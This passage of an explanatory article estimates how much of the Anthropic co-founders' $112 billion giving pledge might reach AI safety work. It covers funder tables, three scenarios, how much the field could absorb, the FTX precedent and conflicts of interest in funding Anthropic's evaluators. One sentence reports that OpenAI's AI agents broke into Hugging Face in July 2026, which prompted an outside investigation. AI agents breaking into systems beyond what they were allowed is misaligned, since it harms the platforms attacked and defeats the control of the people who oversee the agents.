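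The lockup makes that bet close. Amodei earlier gave 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, worth about $526 million at the 4 December price. If that gift counts, adding all of his IPO proceeds would bring the total to about $806 million. To pass $1 billion at that price, he would need to donate about 1.7 million more shares, and he would have only a few weeks in the spring to do so unless his lockup allows earlier gifts.

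## How much of it might pay for AI safety work

No co-founder has publicly committed any part of the pledge to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Any estimate therefore depends on what the seven have supported in the past and on how much more money the field could use.

### The co-founders' known interests

Most of the evidence concerns Dario Amodei, and much of it points towards global health. GiveWell, for which he wrote his 2010 guest post, recommends charities that provide malaria medicine, bed nets and vaccines in poor countries. The two examples of good philanthropy in his January essay, the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, are also best known for their health work. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Amodei and Jack Clark have signed the Giving What We Can pledge,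 a public promise to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities in causes they choose.

Jared Kaplan's story of discussing charity with Amodei on a car journey is about investigating many causes and then funding the ones that do the most good. That is the central idea of effective altruism, a movement with close personal ties to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, works at the company and co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions.

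In public, the Amodeis keep their distance from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the label and thought it "a bit of an outdated term", which some effective altruists found evasive. But even a co-founder who embraced the movement might spend little on AI safety, because effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. At least one co-founder reportedly plans a gift to Trump Accounts, which falls under none of these causes.

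The seven co-founders have built their careers around AI safety, which is the main reason to expect them to fund it. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's newly rich staff spent their money on improving their own industry, since they know it best. But Anthropic already pays for safety research, so the co-founders may feel that their own money should go to something else.

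### What the field spends now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete recent list of donors. Manifund, a website where people fund projects, updated the list on 1 November.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
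| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | n/a | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The total is rough because some money is counted twice when funders give to one another, and because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants in this area by November. An online estimate with a narrower definition put the 2026 figure at $1.6 billion. Neither number includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

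Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected total. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, is about 14 times as large.

### Three scenarios

A simple formula gives the yearly amount for AI safety:

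pledge value × fulfilment rate × share for AI safety ÷ years

The scenarios below all use the $112 billion valuation. The other inputs are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range.

| Scenario | Fulfilment rate | Share for AI safety | Years | Amount per year | Compared with 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 percent | 5 percent | 20 | $0.1 billion | 5 percent |
| Middle | 50 percent | 20 percent | 10 | $1.1 billion | 60 percent |
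| High | 100 percent | 50 percent | 10 | $5.6 billion | 3 times |

In the low scenario, the seven co-founders together would be about as important to the field as Macroscopic or Astralis is today. In the middle scenario, they would give slightly more than Coefficient Giving does now, and in the high scenario, far more than any existing funder. At the share price of 4 December, each amount would be nearly 40 percent higher.

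The high estimate is about 56 times the low one, mostly because the share for AI safety varies tenfold, while the fulfilment rate varies less than threefold and the number of years twofold. A public statement from the co-founders about which causes they plan to fund would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on how often billionaires fulfil their pledges.

The middle scenario is somewhat optimistic. If the co-founders fulfil 25 to 50 percent of the pledge over 20 years, which is the planning assumption, a 20 percent share would give AI safety about $0.3 billion to $0.6 billion a year. But one online commentator guessed that 17 percent of the co-founders' whole stake would go to good AI safety work. That would be about $24 billion at the IPO price, twice the middle scenario's total.

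### Whether the field could spend it

Recent growth in funding suggests that AI safety groups can use much more money than they had two years ago. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's figure for 2025 is higher because it counts more kinds of grant. The largest grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend).

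However, funding commitments grow faster than the work they pay for. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. It is too early to know whether these large grants produce good research at the same rate as the smaller ones did.

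Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. A team leader there made the same point in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026. Grantmakers find projects, check them and recommend how much to give. According to the post, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million, and if the job goes unfilled, that money usually sits in an account for another year. At those rates, the middle scenario would require roughly 11 to 37 additional grantmakers and the high one 56 to 187. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work seriously.

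A commenter who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants doubted that the shortage was so severe. They named five established groups that could each use another $10 million, and said the fund's part-time advisers direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The team leader replied that some groups want money from other donors, and that others could use more but would do less good with it than Coefficient's best alternatives. Most of the new staff would also do slower work, such as spotting a gap in the field and recruiting someone to start an organisation that fills it.

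Both could be right, because a donor who accepts somewhat lower returns can quickly give large sums to established groups, while starting new ones takes much more staff time.

Experienced people are harder to find than grantmakers. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and new organisations need founders and managers as well as researchers. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power. Higher salaries can draw researchers away from AI companies, but they also mean paying more to people who would have done the work anyway. Computing power is easier to buy in large amounts, and some donors expect that projects could eventually spend tens of billions of dollars running AI systems as researchers.

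The field could probably absorb the money in the middle scenario within a few years, since it has just added about $1.3 billion in a single year. Spending $5.6 billion a year well would be much harder, and would probably require large purchases of computing power or many new organisations.

### The argument for giving early

If donations are about to rise sharply, other donors may do more good by giving before they do. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pandemics, argued this in December 2025 using the example of a charity that will receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, bringing the charity's budgets to $1.2 million and $10 million, or split it evenly between the two years, bringing them to $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add 9 percent to this year's budget but only 1 percent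 to next year's.

The early money also gives the charity time to hire and train people, so it can use the later money well. Coefficient Giving has since argued similarly that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years".

Critics replied that the money might come late or never, because Anthropic could fail or its staff could change their minds. Even so, the donor in Kaufman's example may still do better by giving early. Suppose that each doubling of a charity's budget does about the same amount of good, and that next year's $10 million could turn out to be only $1 million. If only $1 million came, splitting the gift would have been better, but only slightly. Giving early is therefore the better choice if the chance of the $10 million is above about 10 percent.

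A stronger objection is that the biggest funders can also anticipate the new donations. If they spend more now as a result, they use up the best early opportunities, and a small donor gains less by hurrying. Coefficient's growth in 2026 suggests that they have begun to do this. Kaufman's argument also works only for causes that the new donors will support. Someone who wants to fund campaigns to halt AI development, for example, has little reason to expect much money from Anthropic's founders in any year.

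The IPO has removed one of the doubts, and the lockup leaves other donors some months in which to give first.

### The warning from FTX

The risk is greater for a charity that hires because it expects gifts. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. His foundation's Future Fund had promised grants to many groups, including ones working on AI safety, and people left their jobs to start new projects. FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried was later imprisoned for fraud. Groups never received grants they had counted on, and some recipients faced demands to return money they had received. One participant in a later online discussion guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made career decisions they would not have made without the FTX money.

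Unlike FTX, Anthropic has a real product and real revenue, and Kaufman told Transformer that no one would claw back donations made from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry crashed. Money that a charity has already received should therefore be safe, but pledges still depend on the share price and the donors' intentions, much as the promised FTX grants did. A prudent charity would plan for growth but wait to sign leases or hire permanent staff until it has received the money or a binding commitment.

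Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That is hard to do in AI safety because Coefficient supplies so much of the money.

### Who pays the people who check Anthropic

Some of the groups that might receive this money evaluate Anthropic's models, comment on its safety plans or campaign for laws that would bind it. If they depended on the co-founders' donations, they might soften their criticism, even if nobody asked them to. If a group kept donated Anthropic shares, a damaging finding about the company could also reduce the value of the group's savings.

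Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay, asks what happens when an AI company's employees become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee the company.

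Critics worry as much about which groups will get nothing. Transformer expects the money to favour model evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work, and thinks groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, are unlikely to receive much. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder may think a pause is a bad idea, so a refusal is weak evidence of bias. But whatever the reason for refusing, the result could be a public debate between well-funded experts and a few volunteers.

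The giving also raises fears about political influence. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. According to Transformer, the group also backs candidates. American charities cannot legally support candidates, so the co-founders could not use a foundation or donor-advised fund for that, but they could use one to pay for policy research. Lawmakers might then hear Anthropic's preferred rules from several think tanks that seem independent but share the same donors.

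The main reply is that someone has to pay for this work, and there are few alternatives. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, argues that governments move too slowly, that their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that companies should not regulate themselves. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a Redwood scientist spent six days at OpenAI investigating with two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The investigation is good evidence that donors can pay for serious scrutiny. But Redwood's grant came from Coefficient, so the investigation doesn't show how such a group would treat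 a company whose founders paid its salaries.

Existing AI safety funding is also partly tied to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were both early investors in the company. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. TNW warns that if more of the field's money comes from AI shares, a crash would shrink the budget for scrutiny when scrutiny might be most needed.

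### Possible safeguards

Some AI safety groups refuse money from people at AI companies. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation turns down money from major AI companies and their employees. These rules protect the groups' independence well, but they would prevent the co-founders from funding some of the work that most needs money.

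A donor can let an intermediary choose the grants. If the donor really gives up the choice, a group's income depends less on its findings. Some dependence remains, because an intermediary that hopes for another large gift has a reason to avoid offending the donor. Participants in online discussions have proposed a firewall that would keep people with financial or family ties to Anthropic out of decisions about groups that assess the company.

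Charities could also sell donated shares at once, which would end their direct interest in the stock price. Coefficient Giving has gone further and now donates any shares it gets from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy work might affect.

The co-founders could use a similar arrangement to support AI safety indirectly. Coefficient has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's global health work this year. If the co-founders took over some of that funding, Coefficient could spend more on AI safety without passing any Anthropic money to the company's evaluators. No one has announced such a plan, but it would suit what is known of Amodei's interests.

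The remaining safeguard is to have many funders. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another funder can allow Coefficient Giving to give about a dollar more. The co-founders' money would at first help these groups diversify. If other funding stayed at its 2026 level, the co-founders would supply nearly 40 percent of the field's money in the middle scenario. In the high scenario they would supply about 75 percent, and many groups could not accept their full share without relying on one source for more of their money than they want.
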